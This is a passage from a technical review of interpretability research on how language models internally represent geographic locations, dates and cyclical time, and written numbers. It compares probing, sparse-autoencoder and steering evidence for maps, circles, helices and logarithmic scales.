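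Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, intervened more directly in two older models, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo. They adjusted the activations for a city to make a probe's estimate of its location more or less accurate, and the models' predictions of the city's country improved or worsened accordingly.

This shows that the models use something the probe reads, but not whether that something is a map. Pushing the representation of Cairo towards the city's true coordinates could strengthen a feature for Egypt, which would also improve a prediction of the country. A better test would shift a city's represented location by a few hundred kilometres within its own country and check whether the model's answers about climate or nearby towns change to match.

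Chen and colleagues also found that nonlinear probes consistently did better than linear ones, unlike in Llama-2. Their nonlinear probes could have several layers, and they scored predictions by distance on a globe, so their results aren't directly comparable with those for Llama-2.

### Scale and regional bias

In *On the Scaling Laws of Geographical Representation in Language Models*, Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) fitted the same kind of probe to several families of models, from very small ones up to Llama-2. R² rose steadily with model size in every family. Repeating the activations to make them longer did not raise R², so the larger models' higher scores don't come just from giving the probe more numbers to use.

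In the Pythia family, larger models had smaller errors on every continent, but the gap between continents did not narrow much. Errors became more unequal across countries as model size increased, as measured by the Gini coefficient. For Pythia-1B, errors were largest in Oceania, South Asia and South America. Errors were smaller for countries whose names occur more often in the training text, although the correlation was mild, and a place's population made no difference.

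These results are equally compatible with a code that the model builds up country by country, as it trains on enough text about each, and with a single map that is less precise for places with little training text.

Newer models also name countries more accurately than cities. *GPSBench* (2026) tests whether models can name the place at given coordinates. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro names the right country 96.8% of the time but the right city only 23.0% of the time. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, gets 59.4% of countries and 1.0% of cities right. Across the models, 80.4% of the answers with the wrong city still have the right country. A model with only country features would answer like this, but so would one with a continuous map and errors of a few hundred kilometres, because errors of that size usually give the wrong city but often the right country.

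### When the natural shape is a sphere

Latitude and longitude describe a flat map, but the Earth is round. Fiji is at about 178 degrees east and Samoa at about 172 degrees west, so their longitudes differ numerically by 350 degrees, although the two places are only 10 degrees apart. If a model represented places as points spread evenly over a perfect three-dimensional globe, a linear probe would have an R² of 0.99 for latitude but only 0.56 for longitude.

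Llama-2-7B scores 0.88 for both latitude and longitude. This is weak evidence against a plain globe, since few places lie near the jump in longitude in the middle of the Pacific. *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.931 in a test that treats longitude as a loop, and suggests that the model may represent it as one. But the texts in that test included the name of each city's country, so the result is hard to separate from knowledge about countries.

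The night sky is a cleaner test case. In *Sky sphere representation in language models*, Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026) tested seven open models with 32 to 235 billion parameters on the 188 stars, constellations and other objects used in the previous section's test of co-occurrence theory. They inserted each name into 25 unfinished sentences about closeness in the sky, such as "on star maps X lies beside", none of which mentions coordinates.

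They then fitted a linear map from the largest principal components to positions on a sphere, leaving out one object at a time and predicting its position from the others. In six of the seven models, the best R² was between 0.65 and 0.85, and the lowest median error was between 12 and 21 degrees. The smallest of these errors are about the radius of a typical constellation, which is 10 to 15 degrees.

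A flat star chart would be another explanation. Its horizontal coordinate, right ascension, is the sky's version of longitude and jumps from 360 degrees back to 0. Two stars on the celestial equator at 350 and 10 degrees are near opposite edges of the chart but only 20 degrees apart in the sky.

Berdnikov and Liokumovich therefore tested how much each coordinate contributed to the squared distances between activations. In the eight largest components, right ascension contributed nothing once they accounted for the sphere's coordinates. The sphere's coordinates contributed strongly, even without the vertical one, which is almost the same in both descriptions. This is good evidence for a round shape, because it tests the distances between activations as well as whether a probe can recover positions.

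Separate yes-or-no features for constellations would not easily produce this result. The probe had to place each object without having been trained on it, and with perpendicular features it would have placed the object near the average of the others. But features shared by neighbouring constellations could help the probe, as in the temperate climate example.

The models also do not always represent stars on a sphere. With general sentences, such as "the temperature of X is", the signal almost disappeared from the eight largest components. The models do not seem to use the sphere to answer questions about coordinates either. When asked directly and allowed to reason first, they located most of the stars and other objects to within 1 degree, far more accurately than the probes did. The probe largely failed only in OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, yet that model located over 70% of the objects to within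 1 degree. The models most likely recall these coordinates as memorised numbers.

### Fragments that form a map

The country objection depends on features for different countries having unrelated directions, which need not be true. *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) studies a model with features for individual street intersections in Manhattan, seemingly an extreme case of a piecewise code. A linear probe fitted to the directions of 80% of the intersections predicted the latitude and longitude of the rest with an R² of 0.988, so the directions themselves form a map. An untrained model of the same design scored 0.534 and 0.474, so not all of this structure comes from training. The study doesn't show that the model uses this arrangement.

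Whether a model's representations of locations form a connected shape seems to depend on its training task. Core Francisco Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, trained small transformers from scratch on geometry problems about 5,075 real cities. The training data identified the cities only by code names, as in "dist(c_0865,c_4879)=769", and never included coordinates. A model trained on distances arranged the cities in thread-like shapes, one trained on angles arranged them on a two-dimensional surface, and one trained on compass directions produced fragmented clusters.

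A linear probe could still recover the coordinates in most cases, which is direct evidence that very different shapes can all pass the usual test. When Core Francisco Park trained one model on all seven tasks, the map of the world became visible in its largest principal components without any probe. Language models also answer many kinds of questions about places, which may lead them to form a connected map. But unlike these small models, they also learn from text full of country names.

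He then added 100 invented cities in the Atlantic to the model trained on all seven tasks. Further training on angle problems about the new cities helped the model use them in the other tasks too, but training on distance problems taught it to use them only for distances. A model can therefore represent the locations of the old cities well and still fail to add new ones to the same representation.

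How a location is given to the model also matters. Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models*, fine-tuned three recent open models to describe locations in Los Angeles and London from Airbnb listings. Some versions received the coordinates as text, others as a grid cell number, and another as a list of 144 numbers that change smoothly with position.

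Text worked best overall for locations in the training data, while the smooth code almost always did better in areas that the training data left out. The difference was often small. In Los Angeles, for example, gpt-oss-20b's descriptions scored 0.552 for similarity to the real ones with the smooth code and 0.533 with text. Copying descriptions from the nearest known locations scored 0.521.

Chu and colleagues also grouped the models' activations into clusters and coloured a city map by cluster. Before fine-tuning, the colours were scattered almost at random. After fine-tuning, they formed many isolated patches when locations were given as grid numbers or text, and larger connected regions when locations were given in the smooth code. Some of that smoothness must come directly from the input. Ordinary language models receive places as names or digits, so their activations at the scale of a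 city are probably closer to the patchy maps.

The evidence suggests that Llama-2's code for location is piecewise, with related pieces. Countries account for most of the probe's accuracy. The probe also recovers the relative positions of left-out countries, which rules out purely separate features. Some order remains within countries, so the code has finer levels too. The probe fails on left-out continents, which makes a single straight line for latitude unlikely.

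This is close to Gurnee and Tegmark's own conjecture of a "discretized hierarchical mesh", in which the model would represent a place as a mixture of nearby reference points, at the level of continents, countries and smaller areas. The log-odds theories could account for the individual regions as yes-or-no attributes. But they don't explain why neighbouring regions should have similar directions, and the map depends on that similarity.

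## Years, months and weekdays

The activation for a city's name encodes much more than latitude, so the shape of the latitude code is hard to isolate. Dates are easier to study because the text usually states the value. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found twentieth-century years arranged along a curve in OpenAI's GPT-2 small (2019), though they were not searching for years specifically.

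They used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns a long list of fixed vectors and rewrites each activation as a weighted sum of a few of them. A concept with a single direction needs only one vector. Two vectors could reproduce a whole circle, but almost every point on it would need both, and training penalises the autoencoder for each vector it uses. It therefore tends to learn many vectors that point to different places around the circle, and to rewrite each point using only the vectors near it. When Engels and colleagues trained an autoencoder on an artificial circle, ten vectors spread out in this way.

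Engels and colleagues sorted the vectors into 1,000 clusters by cosine similarity, because vectors for the same circle should have high similarity to their neighbours. They then rebuilt the layer 7 activations from one cluster at a time and plotted the largest principal components. One cluster contained the weekdays, another the months and a third the years from 1900 to 1999, each in calendar order around a ring.

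To check that these rings were not found by chance, Engels and colleagues scored every cluster on whether it splits into simpler parts. Latitude and longitude, in their example, can be separated because they are independent features that happen to occur together. The two coordinates of a circle depend on each other, because when one is at its maximum the other must be zero. By this measure the weekdays ranked 9th of the 1,000 clusters, the years 15th and the months 28th. The ranking depends somewhat on how the scores are combined, and another method put the months 105th. Engels and colleagues couldn't explain why the search found so few interpretable examples.

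### A bent timeline

A ring is a strange shape for years, because years don't wrap around and 1999 isn't next to 1900. *Calendar feature geometry in GPT-2 layer 8 residual stream* gives the intuitive reason to expect a line instead, since there are as many years between 1800 and 1824 as between 2000 and 2024.

*The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* plotted the same GPT-2 activations in three dimensions and found that the ring is actually an open curve that also bends into the third dimension. This resembles the rippled horseshoe that Karkada and colleagues derive for open ranges. To measure position along the curve, the paper linked each activation to its ten nearest neighbours and added up the distances along this network from 1900. The resulting order matched the calendar with a Spearman correlation of over 0.99 and a Kendall correlation of 0.97. The Kendall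 figure means that about 98.5% of pairs of years are in the right order.

The spacing is less regular than the order. Recent years lie further apart than early ones, and distances along the curve fit the logarithm of (2019 − year) with a correlation of 0.99. On that scale, the decade from 1989 to 1999 is 4.6 times as long as the decade from 1900 to 1910, and the halfway point of the century is about 1970. One plausible reason is that GPT-2's training text gave it more reason to distinguish 1995 from 1998 than 1905 from 1908. The paper tried the logarithmic scale only after the calendar scale had failed, and chose 2019 because GPT-2 came out that year, so the good fit is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be.

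### Why a cycle needs two directions

Months can't lie on a straight line if December is to be next to January, whereas years could, even though GPT-2 doesn't arrange them that way. If the months lie evenly on a circle and we measure them along the direction from July to January, April and October have the same reading, and so do March and November. Any other direction has the same problem, because the reading must fall as much as it rises over a full circle.

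January and July are opposites, and so are April and October. The two differences are perpendicular, so identifying a month requires both. The binary definition of a concept therefore fails for cycles, even with pairs of opposites. The softmax can still handle cycles, because a periodic kernel over months places the contexts on a circle.

Engels and colleagues tested whether models use such circles by giving them prompts like "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". Llama 3 8B answered 29 of 49 weekday questions and 143 of 144 month questions correctly, and Mistral 7B answered 31 and 125. GPT-2 has both circles but answered only 8 and 10 correctly, so a model can represent weekdays and months in circles without being able to calculate with them.

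In Llama and Mistral, they took the activation at the starting day's token, reduced it to its five largest principal components and fitted a linear map from those to a circle. They then moved the position on the circle to another day's and replaced the rest of the activation with its average over all prompts, so the two coordinates on the circle were the only information about the day left at that token. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as swapping in the entire activation from a prompt about the other day. The effect faded around layers 15 to 17, by which point the model had copied the day to the last token.

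Mistral's answer also followed the angle for points inside and outside the circle. Steering in the plane that the autoencoder had found worked too. At layer 8 of Mistral 7B, it brought the average log-odds of the old answer against the new one to −2.01, compared with −2.58 for a circle fitted to the weekday prompts. At layer 6, the autoencoder's plane still gave −2.32, while the circle fitted at layer 8 had no effect (0.03). This makes it unlikely that the circle is just a by-product of fitting a probe to seven days.

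*The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* found that the loops for weekdays and months in Mistral 7B also bend into a third dimension, which a plot of two components doesn't show. Co-occurrence theory predicts these bends from its higher-frequency waves.

### Comparing candidate shapes

Looking at plots is a poor way to choose between a line, an arch and a circle. Tiblias and colleagues used supervised multidimensional scaling to compare seven candidate shapes on the same activations: a line, a half circle, logarithmic versions of both, a smooth circle, a circle of discrete steps, and unordered clusters. Each prompt described three people and ended with an unfinished sentence about them, such as "The first person that took a bus was". The table gives the best-fitting shape in five instruction-tuned models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 2 to 70 billion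 parameters.

| What varies | What the prompt asks for | Best-fitting shape |
|---|---|---|
| Day of the year | First or oldest person | Circle in all five |
| Day of the year | Person born in a given season | Clusters in all five |
| Day of the year | Person born in a warm or cold month | Clusters in three, logarithmic half circle in two |
| Historical event, 1900 to 2000 | Oldest person | Half circle in all five |
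| Duration, 1 day to 4 years | Whose workshop ends first | Logarithmic line in all five |
| Frequency, daily to every 6 years | Who does something more often | Logarithmic line in all five |
| Time of day | Last person to do something | Circle in four, half circle in one |
| Time of day | Person who acted in a given part of the day | Clusters in all five |

Historical events are the most useful case for years because the prompts named events, such as the day Pius X became Pope, without giving the year, so the digits of a date can't have produced the half circle. The result suggests that a bent timeline isn't limited to GPT-2 or to year tokens. The half circle was less stable in the three models without instruction tuning. Other shapes fit better in two of them, but they answered only 1% of the questions correctly and their scores varied a lot.

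The model's representations of the same dates can also have different shapes at different positions in a prompt. In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, they form a circle at the date itself. By the end of a prompt about who was born in summer, they have separated into clusters, roughly as Park and colleagues' theory of categories would predict.

The logarithmic results need more caution. Tiblias and colleagues point out that their durations and frequencies were spaced logarithmically, which may have produced the compression. Their comparison also does not test the spacing in GPT-2, because their logarithmic candidates stretch the low end of a scale, which for dates would be the early years.

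A more general limitation is that the method allows any linear map from the activations to the candidate shape, including maps that stretch some directions and ignore others. One such map can turn the idealised horseshoe of years into a straight line, and another can turn it into a half circle. The best-scoring shape is the one that a linear map recovers most accurately, but the activations may lie on something more complicated. This may be one reason the scores were so close.

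### Steering along the curve

Steering tests the shape more directly. If the model uses the curve, moving an activation along it should have a different effect from moving it in a straight line between the same two points. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) compared the two routes in Llama 3.1 8B. Two of its tasks were cyclic (weekdays and months) and two were sequential (letters of the alphabet and ages). One age prompt was "Alice is 7, Bob is 5 years older. How old is Bob?"

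At layer 28 of 32, they averaged the activations for each correct answer and drew a smooth curve through the averages in order. They drew a second curve through the model's average output probabilities for each answer. They then replaced the activation with 50 points along each route and measured how far the outputs deviated from the second curve. In the table, a lower deviation means that the outputs are closer to those the model produces without steering.

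| Task | Correlation with output distances, along the curve | Correlation with output distances, straight line | Deviation when steering along the curve | Deviation when steering straight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

Probability moved through the values in order along the curve, from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday. On the straight route, it jumped between values that aren't neighbours, and near the middle, unrelated tokens sometimes became more likely than any single answer.

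Wurgaft and colleagues also worked backwards, searching for activations that would make the outputs follow their usual curve. The paths they found matched the activation curve with an R² of 0.75 to 0.78 for weekdays, months and letters, and 0.47 for ages. For straight lines, the R² was between 0.23 and 0.42.

The correlations of 0.999 are weaker evidence than they look, because two curves that pass through 26 letters in the same order will have nearly proportional distances almost regardless of the spacing. Even if every second step on one curve were twice as long as the others, the correlation would still be 0.999. The steering results are better evidence, because the way Wurgaft and colleagues drew the curves does not guarantee them.

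The ages are especially relevant to the log-odds theories because age is a true scalar quantity. If the model's uncertainty about ages followed a bell curve of fixed width, the contexts would lie on a straight line at the final layer, and the point halfway between 30 and 70 would favour 50. Llama doesn't behave like this four layers before the final one, though the last four layers may account for some of the difference. Training also hardly constrains the odds between distant values, so we had little reason to expect a straight line over such a long range.

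### What lies between Monday and Tuesday

A smooth curve through the seven weekdays also includes the positions between them, which the model may not use. Engels and colleagues found some evidence that it does use them. In layer 30 of Mistral 7B, "very early on Monday" shifted the representation of Monday towards Sunday, and "very late on Monday" shifted it towards Tuesday. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, Not a Ring*, tested the positions between weekdays more thoroughly and concluded that the weekdays are seven separate states that happen to lie in a circle.

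They fitted the same kind of curve but steered at layer 2, at the weekday in sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train", so most of the network still had to process the altered activation. As they moved the activation around the ring at constant speed, the output changed little near each weekday and rapidly between weekdays. Steering at layer 28 gave a smoother change, in line with what Wurgaft and colleagues had reported. Steering at layer 2 produced the same uneven change on the arithmetic prompts from "Manifold Steering", so the choice of prompts doesn't explain the difference.

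Gupta and colleagues also measured how strongly a tiny change at layer 2 affects the activation at layer 28. This sensitivity had seven minima, one at each weekday. For changes along the ring, it was 3.7 times as high between weekdays as at them in Llama-3.1-8B, 6.7 times in Mistral-7B and 1.3 times in GPT-2 XL. When they combined changes in all directions, the ratios fell to 1.12, 1.30 and 1.01. Earlier studies had found low sensitivity around the activations that models normally produce, so the activations between weekdays may be abnormal. But Gupta and colleagues accept that nobody knows what causes these regions of low sensitivity or how reliably they mark normal activations.

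They then looked for anything that might lie in the gaps between weekdays, starting with the time of day. Clock times shifted the weekday's position on the ring by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring weekdays are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. In sentences like "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", moving the weekday halfway to its neighbour changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large shift along a separate direction from early to late, outside the ring, changed the prediction by one to two hours. So Llama does represent the time of day, but outside the ring, and the contrast between "early" and "late" gives a direction that works for steering.

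The next experiment tested uncertainty, with sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." As the two days became more equally likely, the activation moved 21 to 27% towards the centre of the ring and stayed aligned with one of the two days. This is weaker evidence against a continuous ring than it may seem, because an even chance of Monday or Thursday has two peaks, like the photograph from either 1900 or 1950. A softmax model would have to place such a context off the ring even if the ring were continuous.

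Finally, they collected 49,678 excerpts from web text that ended in a weekday. The activations for each day had a spread of 0.65 times the radius of the ring. To separate out the effect of context, they ended each excerpt with each of the seven weekdays in turn and subtracted the average of the seven activations. The spread fell to 0.23, leaving seven distinct clusters. Context therefore moves the activations for all seven days together and hardly rotates them. The clusters are unsurprising because every excerpt ended in one of seven words.

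For weekdays, Gupta and colleagues have the better case. The response at layer 28 could be smooth simply because that layer is close to the output, where small changes in the activation lead fairly directly to small changes in the logits. Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge a related limitation, that the model's output in all their language tasks is the concept itself. Gupta and colleagues also cite work by Feucht and colleagues showing that a model can represent a cyclic concept as a circle without using the circle for the calculation. None of this undermines the finding by Engels and colleagues that changing the position on the circle from one day to another changes the answer.

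### Whether the objection applies to years

The objection is about the gaps between neighbouring values, which are much smaller relative to the range for years than for months or weekdays. Rounding every date in a century to the nearest year would lose 0.01% of the variance, whereas rounding a range to seven steps loses 2%. The curve could therefore be an almost continuous code for the century even if no point on it corresponded to a moment between 1920 and 1921. Each year between 1920 and 1940 also has its own activations, so a curve through them relies far less on interpolation.

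But years could have plateaus on a larger scale. Later layers might, for example, treat most of the 1920s alike and then change their response sharply at 1930. The curve in GPT-2 can't rule this out, because it shows where the years lie, not how later layers respond to movement between them. Gupta and colleagues left continuously varying concepts to future work. The closest evidence is from the ages in "Manifold Steering", but those results are from layer 28, where even the weekdays looked smooth. Modell's steering of release years shows that changing years in much earlier layers affects answers, but it doesn't show whether the effect is gradual.

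A better test would steer the representation of a year along the curve from 1920 to 1940 at an early layer and record the model's answers at points in between. If the spacing of the years resembles GPT-2's, equal distances along the curve would cover fewer of the later years than the early ones even without plateaus, so the experimenter would have to correct for the spacing before looking for steps in the answers.

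## Written numbers

The years of one century are numerically close, since 1999 is only 5% larger than 1900, so it makes little difference whether a model spaces them evenly or by their logarithms. Numerals in general run from 1 into the billions, and over that range the difference is enormous. Researchers have found evidence for a logarithmic scale, a separate code for each digit, and a mixture of numerical value and spelling. The title of one well-known paper also suggests that the scale is linear.

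### What "linearly" means

In *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024) asked Llama-2 and Mistral 7B to add numbers of 2 to 10 digits. They fitted ridge probes to the activation at the last digit of each number. R² was high at every layer, even the first, and a small neural network did no better than these linear probes.

Every probe predicted the logarithm of the number, because the raw values covered too wide a range for a stable regression. "Linearly" in the title means that a linear probe can recover the logarithm, not that the activations space numbers evenly. The dataset had 1,000 questions for each length. On such numbers, a linear probe for the logarithm would have an R² of about 0.30 if the activations encoded numbers only as evenly spaced points on a line. The high scores are therefore evidence that the activations also encode numbers in some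 other way.

These results are also weak evidence for a logarithmic line. On the same numbers, a probe given only each number's digit count would score 0.99, because nearly all the variation in the logarithm comes from length. Llama-2 and Mistral 7B can easily obtain the length because they use one token per digit. At the first layer of Llama-2 7B, the probe's predictions formed horizontal bands, one for each length.

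By layer 10, the predictions were close to the true values. The probes also did better on the numbers in the question than on random numbers of the same length, so they must have recovered more than length. But at every layer, they came within 1% of the true number less than half the time. R² can be near 1 despite errors of this size when the numbers span nine orders of magnitude.

### Logarithmic compression

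In *Number Representations in LLMs*, AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025) measured the spacing without fitting a probe. They used prompts such as "7=7, 102=102, 15=15, 998=", with numbers from clusters around 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. They then projected the activations at the last equals sign onto their first principal component, which is computed without using the numbers' values.

Their spacing index is the factor by which the gap between clusters grows from one power of ten to the next. On a linear scale, the gaps are 90, 900 and 9,000, so the factor is 10. On a logarithmic scale, the gaps are equal, so the factor is 1. For comparison, they used partial least squares, a kind of linear probe whose direction is fitted using the true values.

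| Model | Rank correlation, numbers | Rank correlation, letter strings | Growth factor, principal component | Growth factor, partial least squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.97 | 0.45 | 0.83 | 2.62 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.54 | 4.65 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.95 | 0.11 | 0.58 | 1.15 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.96 | 0.89 | 1.05 | 14.87 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.41 | 0.56 | 1.14 | 2.00 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.93 | 0.57 | 1.33 | 1.93 |

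Every growth factor on the principal component is much closer to 1 than to 10. Partial least squares gives a higher factor in all six models. In Mistral the factor exceeds 10, although that estimate has a standard deviation of 8.28. The two methods used different layers, which may explain part of the difference. A fitted direction can also combine several components until the result resembles its target, just as a probe can straighten the horseshoe of years. AlQuabeh and colleagues similarly conclude that the supervised method distorts the spacing.

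The numbers in different clusters also differ in length, and length grows roughly with the logarithm of the number, since 10, 100 and 1,000 have 2, 3 and 4 digits. A component that tracked only the length of the text would therefore have a growth factor of about 1. To check for this, AlQuabeh and colleagues repeated the test with random strings of letters. In Pythia and Mistral, the strings fell in order of length almost as reliably as the numbers fell in order of size, so length could explain much of the result in those models. Length is a less likely explanation for Llama-2 and GPT-2 Large, where the letter strings were poorly ordered.

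### Does a short stretch settle the dispute?

In *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, Cacioli (2026) tried to reconcile the linear and logarithmic findings. Weber's law states that the smallest difference people can notice between two quantities is proportional to their size. Cacioli took 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000, averaged the activations for each over five sentences, and compared the distances between these averages with the differences between the numbers and between their logarithms. At the best layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the distances had a rank correlation of 0.93 to 0.96 with the logarithmic differences and 0.51 to 0.69 with the plain differences. The logarithmic differences also fit better at all 16 layers tested in Mistral-7B-Instruct. Digit count explained 8 to 15% of the variation in the distances, compared with 55 to 63% for the logarithm, so digit count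 is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

Cacioli's reconciliation is that a smooth logarithmic scale looks almost linear over short stretches, which lets linear probes succeed. AlQuabeh and colleagues had made the same suggestion. The arithmetic is easy to check with natural logarithms:

- From 100 to 110, the first step (100 to 101) has length 0.00995 and the last (109 to 110) has length 0.00913. The first is only 9% longer, and a straight line fits the eleven logarithms with an R² of 0.9998.
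- From 1 to 1,000, the first step has length 0.693 and the last has length 0.001. The first is about 693 times as long, and R² falls to 0.76.

This could explain why a study of a narrow range would find even spacing, but not the results of Zhu and colleagues, whose numbers ran from 10 to almost 10 billion. Cacioli describes their probes as working better with a linear target than with a logarithmic one, but Zhu and colleagues used the logarithm in all their experiments. Their results are therefore compatible with those of AlQuabeh and colleagues even without the narrow-range explanation.

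The distances don't determine the shape of the code either, since a rank correlation can't detect curvature. The correlation would still be 1 if the numbers from 1 to 1,000 lay on a semicircle, spaced by their logarithms. Cacioli accepts that the method can't identify the underlying format and claims only that the distances are compressed.

The choice of numbers also made some patterns hard to see. Sixteen of the 26 end in 0, so a code for the last digit would put all sixteen at the same point. Cacioli had planned to look for periodic patterns only if the simpler models fitted poorly, and did not look because they fitted well enough.

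Cacioli suggests that the compression comes from how often numbers occur. In 500,000 web documents, the frequency of the number n fell roughly as n^(−0.77), and a system with limited capacity should give more room to common numbers. But if the room were exactly proportional to frequency, the position of n would grow roughly as n^0.23, and the step from 1 to 2 would be about 150 times as long as the step from 999 to 1,000. The models' compression was closer to a pure logarithm, for which that ratio is about 693. Frequency may therefore be only part of the explanation, and the study didn't vary the training text to test it.

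### Two notations and real text

In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) studied questions such as "Which is larger, 5.7 × 10² or 580?" They fitted probes for the numbers' logarithms to seven open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. In Mistral 7B, a single probe for both notations had an R² above 0.998 and a median error of 2.3%. Predicting from the length of these numbers alone would give an R² of about 0.99 but a median error of about 58%, so the median error is better evidence than R² that the model represents magnitude.

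R² fell to 0.51 and the median error rose to 19% on numbers from arXiv papers. Yuchi and colleagues suggest that numbers in papers have many roles, which the model may represent in different subspaces. The probe was probably close for most numbers and very wrong for a minority, since a few large errors can produce a low R².

Probes also transferred poorly between notations. One fitted to ordinary decimals had an R² of 0.56 on scientific notation, and the reverse transfer gave 0.34. The joint probe's high score therefore doesn't show that both notations share one magnitude direction. If the model stored the logarithm of 580 as (9.2, 0) and that of 5.7 × 10² as (0, 9.2), a joint probe could recover both by adding the coordinates. But a probe fitted only to decimals would use the first coordinate and return 0 for every number in scientific notation. Mistral's transfer scores suggest that the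 two notations share part of their code.

Units may have a similar effect. Cacioli found that the same duration in two units, such as "120 seconds" and "2 minutes", had less similar activations than different durations in the same unit.

When Yuchi and colleagues asked the seven models which number was larger, the models answered only 50 to 70% of the questions correctly, but a linear classifier fitted to the activations was 93 to 99% accurate. The models' low scores are partly due to the prompt. The second number was the answer in its single example, and Llama-2 and Mistral almost always chose the second number.

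The models made no errors when comparing two numbers in the same notation. For numbers in different notations, comparing the magnitude probe's estimates worked no better than chance when the values differed by less than about 15%. The models probably need something more precise than this magnitude code for exact comparisons, and the digits are the obvious candidate.

### A circle for each digit

*Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (Levy and Geva, 2025) reports that when Llama 3 8B added seven numbers, most of its wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. When the correct answer was 833, it was more likely to answer 633 or 823 than 831. The model also compared pairs of numbers that differed in one digit, with error rates of 6% for units, 3% for tens and 8% for hundreds. If it stored numbers as slightly noisy values, its wrong sums should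 have been close to the right ones, and pairs that differed only in the units should have been by far the hardest to compare.

They therefore fitted a linear map from the activation to a separate circle for each digit, with 36 degrees between neighbouring digits. On 200 held-out numbers up to 2,000, these probes recovered every digit 91% of the time in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B, averaged over the layers from 3 onwards. With the numbers written in other bases, accuracy was at most 16%, except in base 5, where it was 67% and 72%. A probe that used a single circle for the whole value was correct at most 1% of the time.

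To test whether the model uses the circles, Levy and Geva moved one digit to the opposite side of its circle in prompts such as "375 + 0 =". Moving the tens digit should change 7 to 2 and the answer to 325. The model gave exactly the intended answer in 10 to 15% of cases and came close in about half. Steering a linear code for the number's value towards a chosen number gave the exact answer less than 1% of the time. This is evidence that the digit code affects the answer, but the low rate of exact answers means that other codes may also contribute. Levy and Geva acknowledge that several redundant codes may coexist.

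An experiment by Zhu and colleagues also supports digit codes, despite the title of their paper. They had Mistral 7B add 5678 and 1234. At layer 8, they replaced the activation at the "8" with the activation at the last digit of 9999, from which a probe can recover the whole value. The model answered 6,913, which is 5,679 + 1,234, so only the last digit had changed. Using the whole value would have given 11,233. Replacing the activation at the "5" changed only the first digit, giving the answer to 9,678 + 1,234. The model therefore doesn't seem to use the whole value decodable at the last digit for addition.

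Zhu and colleagues also steered the model's answer by adding the direction of a magnitude probe at the last token. In the best result, the answer increased in 73% of cases. This supports the idea that the model encodes approximate size, but any increase counted as a success, including one from 6,455 to 12,515.

A magnitude probe can score well using digit codes, even without a separate code for size. For numbers from 0 to 999, a linear probe given only the three digit circles has an R² of 0.63 for the value. The error comes mainly from 9 lying next to 0 on each circle. Over a wider range, the probe can do much better by also using the number's length. On numbers like those of Zhu and colleagues, length and the circle for the first digit together give an R² of 0.997 for the logarithm.

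### A helix for addition

Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, proposed that language models encode numbers as a helix, a shape like a coiled spring. In their fit for the numbers from 0 to 99, one coordinate rises steadily with the number, while pairs of other coordinates trace circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers.

The circles let a model add numbers by adding angles. On the circle that repeats every 100, each unit is 3.6 degrees, so 27 + 45 becomes 97.2 + 162 = 259.2 degrees, which is the angle for 72. A small error in this angle could turn 72 into 71 or 73. On the circle that repeats every 10, each unit is 36 degrees, so 27 and 45 are at 252 and 180 degrees. These add up to 432 degrees, and subtracting a full turn leaves 72 degrees, the angle for a last digit of 2. Neighbouring digits are ten times as far apart on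 this circle, which makes the last digit much easier to identify.

A probe could read magnitude well from a helix by using the rising coordinate and ignoring the circles. If that coordinate rises in equal steps, the model has a straight-line code for value within a larger curved code. The code for value could be straight from 0 to 99 and still be compressed over a wider range.

The helix and the digit code both contain a circle for the last digit, but they represent the tens differently. From 29 to 30, the tens digit moves 36 degrees round its circle in the digit code. In the helix, the position on the circle that repeats every 100 moves only 3.6 degrees, as it does whenever the number increases by 1.

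Periodic patterns also appear in the fixed vectors that models assign to number tokens before any layer processes them. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues) reports that different families of language models develop equivalent sine-wave patterns, which are largely interchangeable between models. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues, 2025) finds that the precision of these vectors explains a large part of the models' errors in elementary arithmetic.

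The co-occurrence theory of Karkada and colleagues also predicts waves, but they depend on the length of the range and how association falls with distance. A special role for 10 must come from something else, most likely the way people write numbers.

### Numbers as strings

A numeral is also a piece of text, and "911" may be a telephone number. In *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) asked six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to rate the similarity of every pair of numbers from 0 to 999. They compared the ratings with edit distance, which is the number of characters to insert, delete or replace to turn one string into the other, and with a numerical distance based on logarithms.

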